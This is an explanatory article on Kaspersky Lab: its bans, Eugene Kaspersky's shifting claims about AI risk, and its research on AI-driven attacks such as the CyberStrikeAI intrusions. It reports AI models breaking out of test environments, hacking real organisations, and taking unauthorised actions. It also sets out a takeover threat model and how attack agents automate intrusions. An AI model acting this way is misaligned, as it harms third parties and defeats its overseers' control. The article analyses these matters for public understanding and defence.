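# Eugene Kaspersky and Kaspersky Lab's leadership on AI threats and regulation

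## The company, its founder and the government bans

Kaspersky Lab is a Moscow-based cybersecurity company best known for its antivirus software. Eugene Kaspersky, a Russian programmer who trained in cryptography, co-founded it in 1997 and has been its chief executive since 2007. He and his senior colleagues often speak about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control, how attackers use it, how to secure it and what rules governments should set for it. The United States has banned the company's software, and several other governments keep it off their own computers, because they fear that the Russian state could use it against the people who install it.

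The bans are relevant to how far to trust the company about AI, but a government can have good reason not to run a program whose maker is under Russian jurisdiction and still learn something from that maker's research. How much each ban matters to that question depends largely on what the government did and why.

### The people and the company

Kaspersky was born in 1965 and studied at the technical faculty of the KGB Higher School in Moscow, which trained cryptographers for the Soviet security services. He graduated in 1987 and became a software engineer for the Soviet defence ministry. In 1989 a virus called Cascade infected his computer, and he wrote a program to remove it. Fighting viruses became his hobby and then his career. He founded Kaspersky Lab with several partners, including Natalya Kaspersky, then his wife, who ran it for its first ten years. He is its majority owner, according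 to the *Final Determination* (2024) in which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security banned the company's software.

His schooling comes up in almost every argument about the company. StateWatch's *Yevgeny Kaspersky*, published on a Ukrainian campaign site, cites it and adds that he "always stayed in touch with Russian security services". That continuing contact is an allegation. His 1987 degree is on record, but it is weak evidence of what the company does now.

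Kaspersky Lab served 400 million individuals and about 270,000 organisations worldwide, according to Commerce Department figures quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury sanctions 12 Kaspersky executives* (2024). Its reputation among specialists rests mostly on its Global Research and Analysis Team (GReAT), set up in 2008 to investigate advanced attackers, including those working for states. GReAT helped expose Flame, a spying program found across the Middle East in 2012, and in 2015 it described the Equation Group, a team of hackers whom outside experts widely link to the US National Security Agency (NSA). It has also published research on Turla and Sofacy, two groups that Western governments tie to Russian intelligence.

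Apart from Kaspersky himself, four people do most of the company's talking about AI. Anton Ivanov is chief technology officer and heads research and development. Anna Kulashova is a vice-president responsible for business in Russia and neighbouring countries; in June 2024 she was still managing director for that region, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Kaspersky Lab Leadership in Response to Continued Cybersecurity Risks*. Jochen Michels runs public affairs in Europe, and Genie Gan runs them in Asia-Pacific, the Middle East, Turkey and Africa. Michels and Gan deal with officials and are largely responsible for presenting the company's voluntary ethical principles for AI and its pledges under the European Commission's AI Pact.

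### What antivirus software can see, and what "AI" means in this trade

An antivirus program has to inspect every file a user opens and every program that starts, before either can do harm. Ordinary applications lack permission to do this, so part of the antivirus runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can reach everything on the machine. Its maker regularly sends it new code and new "signatures", the patterns by which it recognises known malware. When the program finds something suspicious, it reports back to the maker, so that a file first seen on one computer can soon be blocked on millions of others. The industry calls this data telemetry, and Kaspersky Lab collects it through the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, KSN can gather a device's IP address and physical location, details of its hardware and software, downloaded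 files, some of the websites its user visits, running applications and account names. Rival products work in much the same way, so customers of any antivirus are trusting its maker with this access and data.

In cybersecurity, "AI" can mean three different things: machine-learning detection, large language models and AI agents. Machine-learning detection, the oldest, uses a statistical model that engineers train to separate harmful files from harmless ones, using many known examples of both. The model only scores new files, and the antivirus blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless files. A large language model is trained on text and produces text or code on request, so it is as useful for writing fraudulent emails as honest ones. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions itself, such as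 running programs, with permissions someone has given it. Kaspersky Lab was using machine-learning detection long before ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, came out in 2022. The company's long experience with AI is mostly in sorting files, and only part of it carries over to language models and agents.

### What the United States did

The first American measure covered only the government's own computers. On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security issued a binding directive to civilian federal agencies. It gave them 30 days to find any Kaspersky Lab products on their systems and 60 days to plan their removal, and required them to start removing the products after 90 days. According to a later US Treasury summary, the department acted because the software has broad access to files and elevated privileges, which attackers could exploit. That December, Congress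 banned the products across the whole federal government through the annual defence act, with effect from October 2018.

Kaspersky Lab sued over both. It mainly argued that the act was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial, which the US Constitution forbids. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument on 30 November 2018, holding that Congress meant to protect federal networks, not to punish anyone. The judges did not find that the company had spied for Russia, and their ruling did not require such a finding.

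On 25 March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Federal Communications Commission put Kaspersky Lab on its Covered List of equipment and services that it considers a threat to national security. The entry appears in OpenSanctions' *Kaspersky Lab, Inc*. The listing only stopped telecoms operators from spending certain federal subsidies on the company's products, and private customers could still buy them.

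In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the sale of Kaspersky Lab's cybersecurity and antivirus software to Americans. The Justice Department had asked Commerce in August 2021 to look into the company. Commerce subpoenaed it in May 2022, served it with a provisional decision in October 2023 and received its written defence in January 2024. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, signed the Final Determination on 14 June, and the department made it public on 20 June. From 20 July Kaspersky Lab could make no new agreements to supply Americans with the banned software. From 29 September it could no longer send updates to existing American customers or run Kaspersky Security Network (KSN) on their machines, and nobody in the country could resell its software or build it into another product. Anyone who breaks these rules risks civil penalties, and a wilful breach is a crime. Americans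 may keep using copies they have already installed, but antivirus software soon becomes much less useful without updates.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's ban does not cover the company's threat intelligence, training or consulting, so long as these are "purely informational or educational in nature". American firms may therefore still read GReAT's findings, but the company may not sell them software that runs on their computers, or keep it updated. The exemption does not mean that Commerce endorsed the research, but it does show that the department saw the danger in the software.

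At the same time, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) separately added two Russian companies in the group, AO Kaspersky Lab and OOO Kaspersky Group, and the British holding company, Kaspersky Labs Limited, to its Entity List. American suppliers now need a licence to send them goods, software or technology that fall under US export rules. A committee of several departments can add a name to the list by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove one.

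The next day, 21 June, the US Treasury sanctioned twelve of the company's directors and senior managers, including Ivanov and Kulashova. It stated expressly that it had not designated Kaspersky, the chief executive, or the company, its parent or its subsidiaries. The sanctions freeze whatever the twelve own in the United States and generally forbid Americans to deal with them. They also extend to any firm in which sanctioned people together own half or more, but the twelve's holdings do not bring the company under that rule because Kaspersky owns the majority of it. The legal ground for the sanctions was that the twelve work in Russia's technology sector. The Treasury did not accuse any of them individually of hacking or spying.

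Kaspersky Lab (2024) called the sanctions "unjustified and baseless" and said they were based on the geopolitical climate and "theoretical concerns" rather than an examination of its products. It then closed its American business. In September 2024 many of its US customers found that their antivirus had removed itself and installed UltraAV, from the American company Pango. Kaspersky Lab had arranged the handover and written to customers about it, though some complained that they hadn't been told it would happen automatically. No harm is known to have resulted, but the switch clearly demonstrated what worried Commerce, because the company had used one remote update to swap a program that had full access to people's computers for a different one.

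### Europe, Canada and Australia

The European Union itself has done little about Kaspersky Lab, although accounts often conflate its actions with those of its member states. In June 2018 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on cyber defence that called for a ban on programs "confirmed as malicious" and gave Kaspersky Lab as the example. The Parliament did not say who had confirmed this. When a member later asked the European Commission for the evidence, the Commission replied in April 2019 that it had no evidence of any problem with the company's products. Kaspersky Lab has quoted that answer ever since, which is fair, although national intelligence services may know things the Commission does not.

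Had the EU sanctioned the company or its founder by December 2026? It appears not. The Ukrainian government's sanctions database recorded no EU measure against the parent company in 2024, in War & Sanctions' *LLC "KASPERSKY GROUP OF COMPANIES*. An entry with data from June 2026, Base's *KASPERSKY*, has the company on Ukrainian, Polish, Taiwanese and American trade lists but on no EU one. The EU has since added a great many Russian names:

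- On 13 July it listed nine people and four companies over cyberattacks, among them the hosting firm Media Land, according to InternetUA's *ЄС запровадив санкції проти низки росіян і компаній за кібератаки* (2026).
- Later that month its 21st package of sanctions against Russia took in the conglomerate AFK Sistema and the domain registrar Beget, as the Russian trade press reported in CNews' *Европа ввела санкции против банков Ozon, Wildberries, разработчиков БПЛА и ПВО* (2026).
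- The 22nd package, on 12 October, was the largest yet, with 826 organisations and 743 people. Between 10 and 20 of the organisations work in software and computing, by the count in CNews' *Под санкции ЕС попали «Аквариус» и «дочки» ГК «Элемент»* (2026).
- On 16 November came 30 more people and two entities, one of them for attacks on government bodies and critical infrastructure, announced in the Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026).

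Neither Kaspersky nor his company is among the names reported from these rounds. Press reports are no substitute for the official annexes, and reporters could have overlooked a minor subsidiary in a list of more than 1,500 names, but they are very unlikely to have overlooked Russia's best-known software company.

Lithuania barred Kaspersky Lab's software from critical infrastructure in 2017, and the Dutch government decided in 2018 to phase it out of its own systems. On 15 March 2022 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advised, but did not require, everyone to replace the company's antivirus with another product. The BSI reasoned that a Russian maker might attack its customers willingly, be forced to attack them, or be hacked and have its software used in an attack. Kaspersky Lab asked the courts to stop the warning and lost that April, first in Cologne and then on appeal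 in Münster. In the same spring Italy told its public bodies to replace Russian security software, and Poland put the company on its national sanctions list. Ukraine has sanctioned both Eugene Kaspersky and the company; StateWatch dates his listing to 19 October 2022.

Canada removed the company's applications from government mobile devices in October 2023 but said it had no evidence that government information had leaked. In February 2025, Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove the software from all their systems by 1 April.

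### Does it matter what the company has done?

The governments' best argument is that Russian law could force Kaspersky Lab to help the Federal Security Service (FSB), even if Kaspersky himself is entirely honest and has never helped a spy. The company still writes most of its code in Russia. Commerce concluded that companies subject to Russian law in this way must help the FSB when it asks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security recorded that Kaspersky Lab did not dispute the obligation. The bureau drew on a 2017 report by Peter Maggs, a specialist in Russian law, who thought that such companies might even have to install equipment supplied by the FSB. In other settings, the company has relied on an opinion from Kaj Hobér of Uppsala University that the main Russian laws on access to communications apply to telecoms and internet services, not to a firm like Kaspersky Lab. This is a respectable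 legal point, but it is unclear how much it would protect the company if the FSB asked for help. It is also odd that the company did not press the point with the bureau, where it mattered most.

Kaspersky Lab replies that nobody has publicly proved any misuse and that it has opened itself to more inspection than its rivals have. In October 2017 it launched its Global Transparency Initiative. Governments and business customers can visit "transparency centres", the first of them in Zurich, to read the source code, updates and detection rules, and to check that the code matches the product on sale. The company moved the storage and processing of threat data from European users to servers in Switzerland, and later did the same for users in North America and elsewhere. It pays outside auditors and rewards people who report flaws. In its dealings with Commerce, it also offered to let a trusted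 third party verify its products.

Commerce found all this insufficient, and most of its reasons are good ones. Changes to the American office and its staff would have made little difference while employees in Russia could still access the systems. The same objection applies to the Swiss servers, because who can log in to a server matters more than where it is. The company's leaders can change its internal data rules at any time, and its engineers could get around them by building a weakness into the code. Inspection would also have limited value, because KSN looks for suspicious files using indicators that the company can change daily, so reviewing one version reveals little about later ones.

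The Bureau of Industry and Security also described two other kinds of harm. The company could withhold an update from chosen customers, leaving them exposed, or it could tell Russian hackers which machines run which vulnerable programs, which it learns through its ordinary work. Neither would leave evidence in the code, and an audit seems unlikely to catch them.

Even so, Commerce's case has weak spots. Its detailed answer to the company's proposals is in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot judge it. On the risk to personal data, the bureau rejected the safeguards because none was "completely effective", a standard no antivirus maker could meet. Other states can also compel companies in secret. In the determination, Russia differs from them in its formal status as a "foreign adversary" and its record of attacks on American systems. A company based in Moscow can do nothing about either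 except move its base elsewhere.

The Commerce ban, the BSI's warning and the American court ruling are all based on jurisdiction and access. They would stand even if the company proved it had behaved well, and the lack of evidence of misconduct does not weaken them much. The US government did make a claim about conduct when it added the companies to the Entity List for, in the US Treasury's summary, "cooperation with Russian military and intelligence authorities". It has published no evidence for this. The European Parliament's word "malicious" was also a claim about conduct, and the Commission could not support it.

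The limited public evidence of the company's conduct is unclear. In July 2017 Bloomberg Businessweek printed emails from 2009 in which Kaspersky discussed a project, undertaken at the FSB's request, to counter attacks that flood websites with traffic. The company accepted that the emails were genuine but disputed their meaning. More serious allegations followed that October, when American newspapers, citing unnamed officials, reported that Russian government hackers had used the company's antivirus to find and steal secret NSA files from an agency employee's home computer, and that Israeli spies inside Kaspersky Lab's network had watched such searches. After an internal investigation, the company said its software had detected Equation Group malware on an American computer in 2014 and uploaded an archive for analysis, as designed. It said the archive contained secret material, which Kaspersky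 ordered his staff to delete. In both accounts, the antivirus copied American secrets to the company's servers. The accounts differ on whether the Russian state ever obtained them, and no outsider has been able to settle the question. Even by the company's account, the episode supports the argument from access, because the software took the files while working normally.

Kaspersky Lab reported record revenue of $822 million for 2024, 11% more than the year before, despite losing the United States market. It has looked for growth in countries whose governments have not excluded it, including Brazil, Saudi Arabia and India, and has opened transparency centres in São Paulo and Riyadh. Ministries in these countries face the same technical risk that the US Commerce Department described, but they may well weigh it differently because none of the three countries treats Russia as an adversary.

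## Eugene Kaspersky's view: a tool for attackers, not a rival to people

Kaspersky believes that AI makes criminals much more dangerous but will not turn against people on its own. He has said both since April 2025, but his reasons have changed, and in November 2026 he withdrew one of them in print. He has also argued that AI cannot invent anything and treated this as proof that it cannot take control, but these are different claims, and the evidence bears on them very differently.

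### What he said, and when

Kaspersky (2025) admitted in *AI-Apocalypse Now?*, a post on his blog on 11 April, that he was "not an AI expert – not even close". He nevertheless argued that human-level AI was impossible for now because nobody had the software, the world could not make enough graphics chips, and nobody knew even in theory how such a system would work. Existing programs, he said, had neither common sense nor consciousness. They could destroy humanity if someone deliberately trained them to, but otherwise would not. He told readers that neither they nor their children had anything to worry about.

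He also asked four colleagues and published their conflicting answers. Igor Kuznetsov, the head of GReAT, agreed with him and thought language models were little better than "an advanced parrot". Sergey Soldatov, who runs the company's security operations centre, was sure that real AI would destroy humanity but thought it was a long way off. Vladimir Dashchenko, who works on industrial systems, expected it soon. Vladislav Tushkanov, who heads the company's AI research centre and was the only one Kaspersky called a real expert, would not commit himself. He said that nobody knew how long progress with current methods would last, and that he had often been wrong about what language models would be able to do.

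Later that month, Kaspersky sounded much more worried at GITEX Asia, a technology trade fair in Singapore. "AI is in the hands of the bad guys", he said in a talk reported by the Deccan Herald (2025), though he added that defenders had it too and that his company used it in at least six projects. He told the Press Trust of India that criminals were adopting AI faster than defenders could adapt (The Week, *Eugene Kaspersky sounds alarm on AI-driven cybercrime outpacing traditional defences urges rethink*). He also said faked voices had become so good that people should trust nobody who phones them.

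In a May 2026 interview with the Russian business magazine Ekspert (2026), he said AI would be everywhere, "like electricity", and that people would keep it even if it caused a terrible catastrophe. He contrasted it with the passenger airship, which never recovered from the *Hindenburg* disaster of 1937. He also objected to the Russian name for the technology, *iskusstvenny intellekt*. The English word "intelligence" can mean gathering information, as in "threat intelligence", but the Russian *intellekt* has only one meaning, and he thought current systems fell short of it.

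The following month he went further in remarks to the news site Gazeta.Ru, which the Russian state broadcaster RT quoted in *Касперский: ИИ не перехватит управление у человека* (2026). He said there was no intelligence in AI at all. He described it as just a search engine that could not think up anything new, and said it therefore "categorically" could not take control.

Then on 23 November *Ekspert* ran a column under his own name, *Это не наша война* ("This is not our war", 2026), in which he admitted two mistakes. The first was a prediction, which he had presented with graphs at a company event in 2025, that AI-enabled attacks would grow over the next five years. Criminals completed this "five-year plan" in under two years, he wrote, and the first reports of new attacks came within a month. He gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how far off he was. But he had told the Press Trust of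 India in April 2025 that professional hackers were already using AI to write malicious code, so he was probably wrong about the speed and not the direction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) supports him on the direction, describing attempts to use the company's Claude models for cyber operations, among other abuses.

The other mistake concerned what he calls the "red button". He used to argue that language models posed no danger by themselves, because a model without the means to press the red button would not press it. That argument does not hold for agents, which act on their own towards a goal. He now wrote that an agent with the wrong tool and too few restrictions may well press the button, and that attackers had already learned to exploit this. He still did not believe in the plots of *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*.

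### Can AI invent anything?

As evidence that AI cannot invent, Kaspersky described giving an AI model a puzzle he had made up. He said the model failed because the answer was not on the internet, and that this was why his company still employed mathematicians, who have real intelligence. He did not name the puzzle or the model in the remarks RT quoted, and a month earlier he had told Ekspert that he did not personally use neural networks. Even if everything happened as he described, the test shows only that one model failed at one problem. AI had produced several real inventions by the autumn, and one is enough to refute his claim.

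The clearest involves 3-SAT, a problem in logic. The task is to find out whether some combination of true-or-false choices meets every condition on a list. Each condition involves three of the choices and holds if at least one of them is set the way the condition requires. With *n* choices there are 2^*n* combinations. People had found faster methods than trying them all, but the time those methods needed still grew exponentially with *n*. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no method could avoid this exponential growth. On the hardest cases, any method would need at least about 2^(*cn*) steps, for some constant *c* greater than zero.

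In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the hypothesis false by finding a faster method. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote on his blog that its running time scales roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*). The divisor √log *n* grows without limit, though so slowly that it is still below 4 when *n* is a million. The exponent therefore drops below *cn* for large enough *n*, however small *c* is. Lance Fortnow, another specialist in the field, discussed the result in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The result came with a proof that a computer had checked line by line, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

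Kaspersky's claim about invention is wrong. A search engine could not have returned this result, because nobody had written it down. A search would mostly have found papers that assumed the hypothesis was true, since researchers had relied on it for years to show that other problems were hard. Mathematicians also search among possible proofs, so calling the model a "search engine" in that sense would not distinguish AI from the people he employs.

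He made it in June, before these results, and he did not repeat it in November. He did not take it back either.

### Does it need a mind to take control?

Even if Kaspersky were right that AI cannot invent, it would not follow that AI cannot take control, and his career fighting viruses makes him well placed to know this. The Morris worm of 1988 invented nothing, but it copied itself from machine to machine by a few fixed methods and disabled thousands of computers that its author had not meant to disable. Nor does the ability to invent give AI control, since a model could prove new theorems on a computer with no outside connections without controlling anything. The mathematics results therefore refute his premise without showing that AI can take over.

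Another of his reasons is that AI is "primarily about algorithms [and] mathematical models", as he told Ekspert. This is true, but a computer worm is also an algorithm, and how dangerous an algorithm is depends on what it does and what it can reach.

He also argues that AI has nothing like a human mind. In the May interview, he imagined combining five models that compute differently and adding a random switch. He thought this might be a step towards understanding an animal's brain but would still be far from a model of human behaviour. Randomness does little to distinguish people from language models, which usually pick each word with some randomness already. He may still be right that the models lack consciousness, and a proof about 3-SAT does not settle that. It is harder to see why a lack of consciousness should matter for control.

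Soldatov, the colleague who expected real AI to destroy humanity, compared its motive to that of Agent Smith, the program in *The Matrix* that regards people as a disease. He and his boss both look for something like a will in AI, but they differ on whether a future machine would have a hostile one.

The more serious argument for worry doesn't require AI to have a will, only that a system is good at reaching goals and has some access to the world. More access, more computing power and freedom from interruption help with a great many goals. A system that chooses actions by how well they serve its goal will therefore tend to choose actions that gain these things, unless its training or surroundings prevent it. It does not have to hate anyone or know that it exists. If it is also better than its operators at finding ways round obstacles, they may be unable to stop it. Capability and access are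 therefore enough for concern if the goal is even slightly wrong. Several Anthropic researchers warned in September 2026 that AI acting outside human control could end up destroying humanity, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Axios also used the image of a red button, but meant one that people could press to shut AI off, and reported that none exists. A company can turn off individual servers, but a powerful AI system runs across many of them.

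Kaspersky's advice on agents is a better reply than anything he has said about minds. In his November column he told readers to treat the language model as untrusted and any outside data as potentially hostile. He also told them to keep the parts of a system separate, block any interaction they have not expressly allowed, and require a person's confirmation before an agent does anything irreversible. These precautions do not depend on whether the model is conscious or what it "wants", so an engineer can use the same ones to protect against a hostile model and one that merely makes mistakes.

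People may not keep to it. Kaspersky expects AI to become as common as electricity and to survive any disaster it causes, which would make it hard to switch off. In November he described an experiment by the company Emergence AI, in which agents left to talk to each other for a long time developed a clipped jargon that people struggled to follow. He called this an alarm bell and asked how anyone could control what they did not understand. A person who has to confirm an agent's irreversible actions faces the same problem, and may approve a harmful one without realising it.

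### What happened when agents had access

His best-supported claim is that agents can do serious harm when they have the means. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. It disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's automated search of 141,000 test transcripts had at first missed that case, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

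In its September report, "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", Anthropic explained what went wrong. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's released products. They saw signs that the environment was real but discounted them and carried on. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and reckless but found no attempt to hide it. It has given METR, an independent AI evaluation group, wide access to investigate.

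Most of this fits Kaspersky's view. People set the task and left the connection open, and the models showed no sign of wanting power for themselves. But no criminal was involved. The testers wanted to measure hacking ability, and nobody wanted strangers' systems broken into. Describing AI as "a tool for attackers" leaves out this sort of accident. The accident also fits poorly with his 2025 assurance that AI will do harm on a grand scale only if someone trains it to, though four break-ins are far from the end of humanity.

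Better-configured tests could probably have prevented these four cases. A separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August, is harder to blame on a faulty connection. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, but the model then used it to take a series of actions that nobody had authorised.

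OpenAI's case is the most awkward for Kaspersky. On 21 July the company disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. They gained access on their own, whereas his old argument assumed that a model reaches the button only if a person gives it the means. The November version is easier to defend because he added the condition that someone has failed to restrict the agent enough. But if every escape counts as proof that the restrictions were too weak, the condition can never turn out false, and engineers can't use it to work out how strong the restrictions must be.

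Kaspersky wrote in the same column that no system is completely invulnerable, so a defender facing ordinary attackers should make an attack cost more than it is worth. He also wrote that AI helps attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster. Together, these points mean that containment has to get stronger as an agent gets more capable, and that containment that holds this year's model may not hold next year's. Containment isn't hopeless, but this standard offers a weaker assurance than "categorically cannot".

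### Did he change his mind?

In November Kaspersky openly revised his old argument about language models and the red button. He did not mention what he had said in June, but the two conclusions are consistent if "taking control" means a machine deciding to rule over people. An agent can wreck a company's network while pursuing someone's badly chosen goal, without trying to rule over anyone.

His June reasoning no longer holds, though, because an agent that pursues a goal through its own chain of actions does much more than a search engine. In June he also said that AI helps to process data only under human control, but by November he was worried that people no longer always understand what agents do or why. His reassurance had narrowed too. He wrote that agents were not about to destroy or conquer humanity "in the coming years", whereas in 2025 his reassurance had covered his readers' children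 as well. The narrower claim is easier to defend, and it was sensible to make it after his five-year forecast had just failed. He was also putting off finishing the slides for a talk on AI and cybersecurity in late autumn, because he was certain that another month of developments would force him to rework them.

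## What the company's researchers have found about AI in cyberattacks

Eugene Kaspersky gave no figures when he wrote that AI-enabled attacks had exceeded his forecast. His company's researchers do publish figures and case studies, which cover ordinary malware disguised as ChatGPT, malware that criminals seem to have written with a chatbot's help, and break-ins where an AI agent chose the commands. The largest figures are for the disguised malware, and they show almost nothing about how attackers use AI. The company's best evidence of that comes from a small campaign against educational institutions in the autumn of 2026.

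### Malware disguised as AI products

Kaspersky Lab detected more than 92,000 attacks disguised as AI services between January and early May 2026, according to a press release in Business Cafe, *Kaspersky detected more than 92,000 malware attacks disguised as AI services*. The attackers used the names of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Kaspersky Lab's *Malware attacks on SMBs disguised as AI services surged by five times* reports about 33,300 such attacks on small and medium-sized businesses from January to April, almost five times the 2025 figure.

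None of these attackers needed to use AI. Typically, someone looks for a chatbot's app, finds a convincing fake and installs malware. Criminals have long disguised malware as games and office programs in the same way. Attackers use popular AI services "as a lure", as Dmitry Galov, who heads GReAT's work in Russia and neighbouring countries, put it. A fivefold rise may simply mean that many more people are looking for AI tools. The figure is useful to a small business whose staff choose their own software, but it doesn't measure what attackers can do.

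The counts also depend on who runs the company's antivirus. They come from telemetry, so they cover only attacks the software recognised, and since the 2024 ban they leave out the United States. For a company with 400 million individual users, 92,000 attacks over four months is not a large number. It works out to about one attack for every 4,300 users.

### Did AI write the malware?

The company has better evidence that attackers use AI to prepare their attacks. In October 2025 it described two campaigns, which it named GhostCall and GhostHire, by BlueNoroff, a North Korean group that steals money. The campaigns had been running since at least April that year and targeted cryptocurrency and blockchain businesses in India, Turkey, Australia and elsewhere, according to The Daily Star's *Cybercriminals turn to AI in attacks on Windows and macOS users*. In GhostCall, the attackers invited executives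 to fake video meetings. In GhostHire, they posed as recruiters and sent programmers a coding test that contained malware.

GReAT concluded that BlueNoroff had used AI to improve profile pictures and write code. The evidence about the pictures is strong, because OpenAI adds a hidden label to images made with its tools and the attackers had left that label in their files. Somebody could forge such a label, but BlueNoroff had no obvious reason to.

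Analysts usually have to judge from style whether AI wrote a piece of code, because code is rarely labeled. Microsoft's researchers suspected AI in the code of another North Korean group, Coral Sleet, because it contained emoji and chatty explanatory comments, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage*. Language models often write this way because their developers train them to explain their work to a user. A human programmer might write like this too, or copy the code from a tutorial, so these signs make AI authorship likely but don't prove it. Their absence is even weaker evidence that a human wrote the code, because an attacker can delete the comments, and compiling the code into a finished program removes them anyway.

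In July 2026 the company reported on a hacking group called Armored Likho, which Security Affairs covered under the headline *AI-Generated Malware Powers New Armored Likho APT Campaign*. The group's malware copies small documents from the victim's folders and steals passwords saved in web browsers, as other malware did long before ChatGPT. If AI wrote it, that saved someone some programming, but nobody can tell from the finished malware how much time it saved or whether the group could have managed without AI.

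### The CyberStrikeAI intrusions

On 2 November 2026 Kaspersky Lab published its findings on break-ins it had observed in September and October at educational institutions in parts of Africa and Latin America. The intruders worked with CyberStrikeAI, an open-source program for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays people to break into its own systems to find weak points.

A person gives CyberStrikeAI a goal. A large language model on the attackers' server then picks the tools, writes the commands and reads the results. On the victim's machine, an implant, a small program with no AI in it, carries out each command and sends back the output. The attackers used this setup to automate surveying the network, stealing passwords, moving from one machine to the next and collecting data.

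*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes one intrusion that the researchers reconstructed in some detail. People did the first part by hand. They got in through a database server, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they had installed the implant, the agent took two minutes to secure its foothold and examine the machine, and about five hours to map the network. A few days later, the attackers moved across several machines, collected passwords and exported a database in less than an hour. Three to four days after installing the implant, they controlled domain administrator accounts, which give power over most of an organisation's computers.

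Some headlines mentioned only the final hour of the attack. ebizLatam's *Kaspersky detecta robo de datos en redes educativas* (2026) reported that the data theft took less than 60 minutes, which is correct for the last phase, but the whole intrusion lasted more than two weeks. A school that noticed the break-in during the two quiet weeks could have stopped it before the agent arrived.

It is unclear how much the AI decided for itself. The implant never contacted an AI service, and according to Afriquinfos' *Des cyberattaques pilotées par l'IA contre des établissements d'enseignement* (2026) it behaved like a conventional remote-control tool. The victim's computer shows the commands and when they arrived, but not whether a person or a model chose them. Two minutes is very quick for a person at a keyboard, but an ordinary script could be just as quick. The account of the model's role therefore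 probably relies in part on inference from how CyberStrikeAI is built to work, which is reasonable but easy to overstate.

The company did not tie the attacks to a known group. It pointed to Chinese comments in the scripts, the use of a Chinese internet service and server restarts that mostly fell within business hours. These clues suggest a Chinese-speaking operator but are little help in identifying who employed that person.

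### Was it the first?

CNews called the study the "first detailed technical analysis" of a real AI-automated attack on organisations. That claim is hard to defend, because Anthropic had reported a year earlier, in November 2025, that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a handful of decisions. Kaspersky Lab could fairly answer that Anthropic's report had little technical detail, since outside researchers complained at the time that it gave them little to check.

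This answer does not work against the findings of Trend Micro, a Japanese security company. In May 2026, the company described a campaign that had begun in late 2025 against governments, banks, airlines and retailers in Latin America. The attacker had left a server poorly protected, and the investigators found the attacker's conversations with the AI agent on it. Those conversations are better evidence of who did what than anything on a victim's machine. In July, the security company Sysdig also reported a ransomware case.

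Other companies have also claimed firsts. In September, Cisco's security researchers announced the first reported implant with autonomous AI control (Fetterman, 2026, *The Closed Quorum*). Two weeks after Kaspersky Lab's study, Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Each claim depends on how narrowly its author defines the category. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, more cautiously called a part-human, part-AI ransomware attack only the first of its kind that the security company Bitdefender had investigated.

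### What other investigators found

The study was late, but other companies have since described attacks very similar to what it describes. The closest match is a break-in at an unnamed internet service provider, which Microsoft analysed in a report published on 1 December. The attackers were querying subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers about seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered. Within 13 minutes they had planted remote-control programs on three more servers, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). When an attempt failed, they changed the account, tool or route and tried again.

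Microsoft connected the attack to CyberStrikeAI because the server that controlled the hacked machines also hosted the tool's control page, but it said this did not show how the operator and the AI had divided the work. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes the operation as setting up one of its internal connections "autonomously", which is more than Microsoft had established. Microsoft also found seven other intrusions with similar patterns, at organisations including a government body, a railway operator and a university. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) notes that Microsoft could not link them to a single operator or confirm that CyberStrikeAI was involved.

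The American company CrowdStrike had more evidence. Its *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked spying group that began using a similar tool, ARTEX, on 17 October. In 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defence companies. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which the operator stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. The transcripts support Kaspersky Lab's account, in which a person sets the goals and a model works out the steps.

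It is less clear how often the group succeeded. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) gives 140 compromised targets in its headline. Zorz reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the break-in at nine organisations. Both could be true, because intruders can get into a system and then do nothing that an investigator can confirm, but nine is the safer number for serious harm.

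ARTEX's developer has since removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub, after attackers began abusing it. ThreatBook, the company that acquired CyberStrikeAI in late September, discontinued the open-source version in late November. These changes probably won't make much difference, because people who already have copies of the tools can keep using them, and the operator behind the attack on the internet provider had already replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified ARTEX.

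### Faster, or also new?

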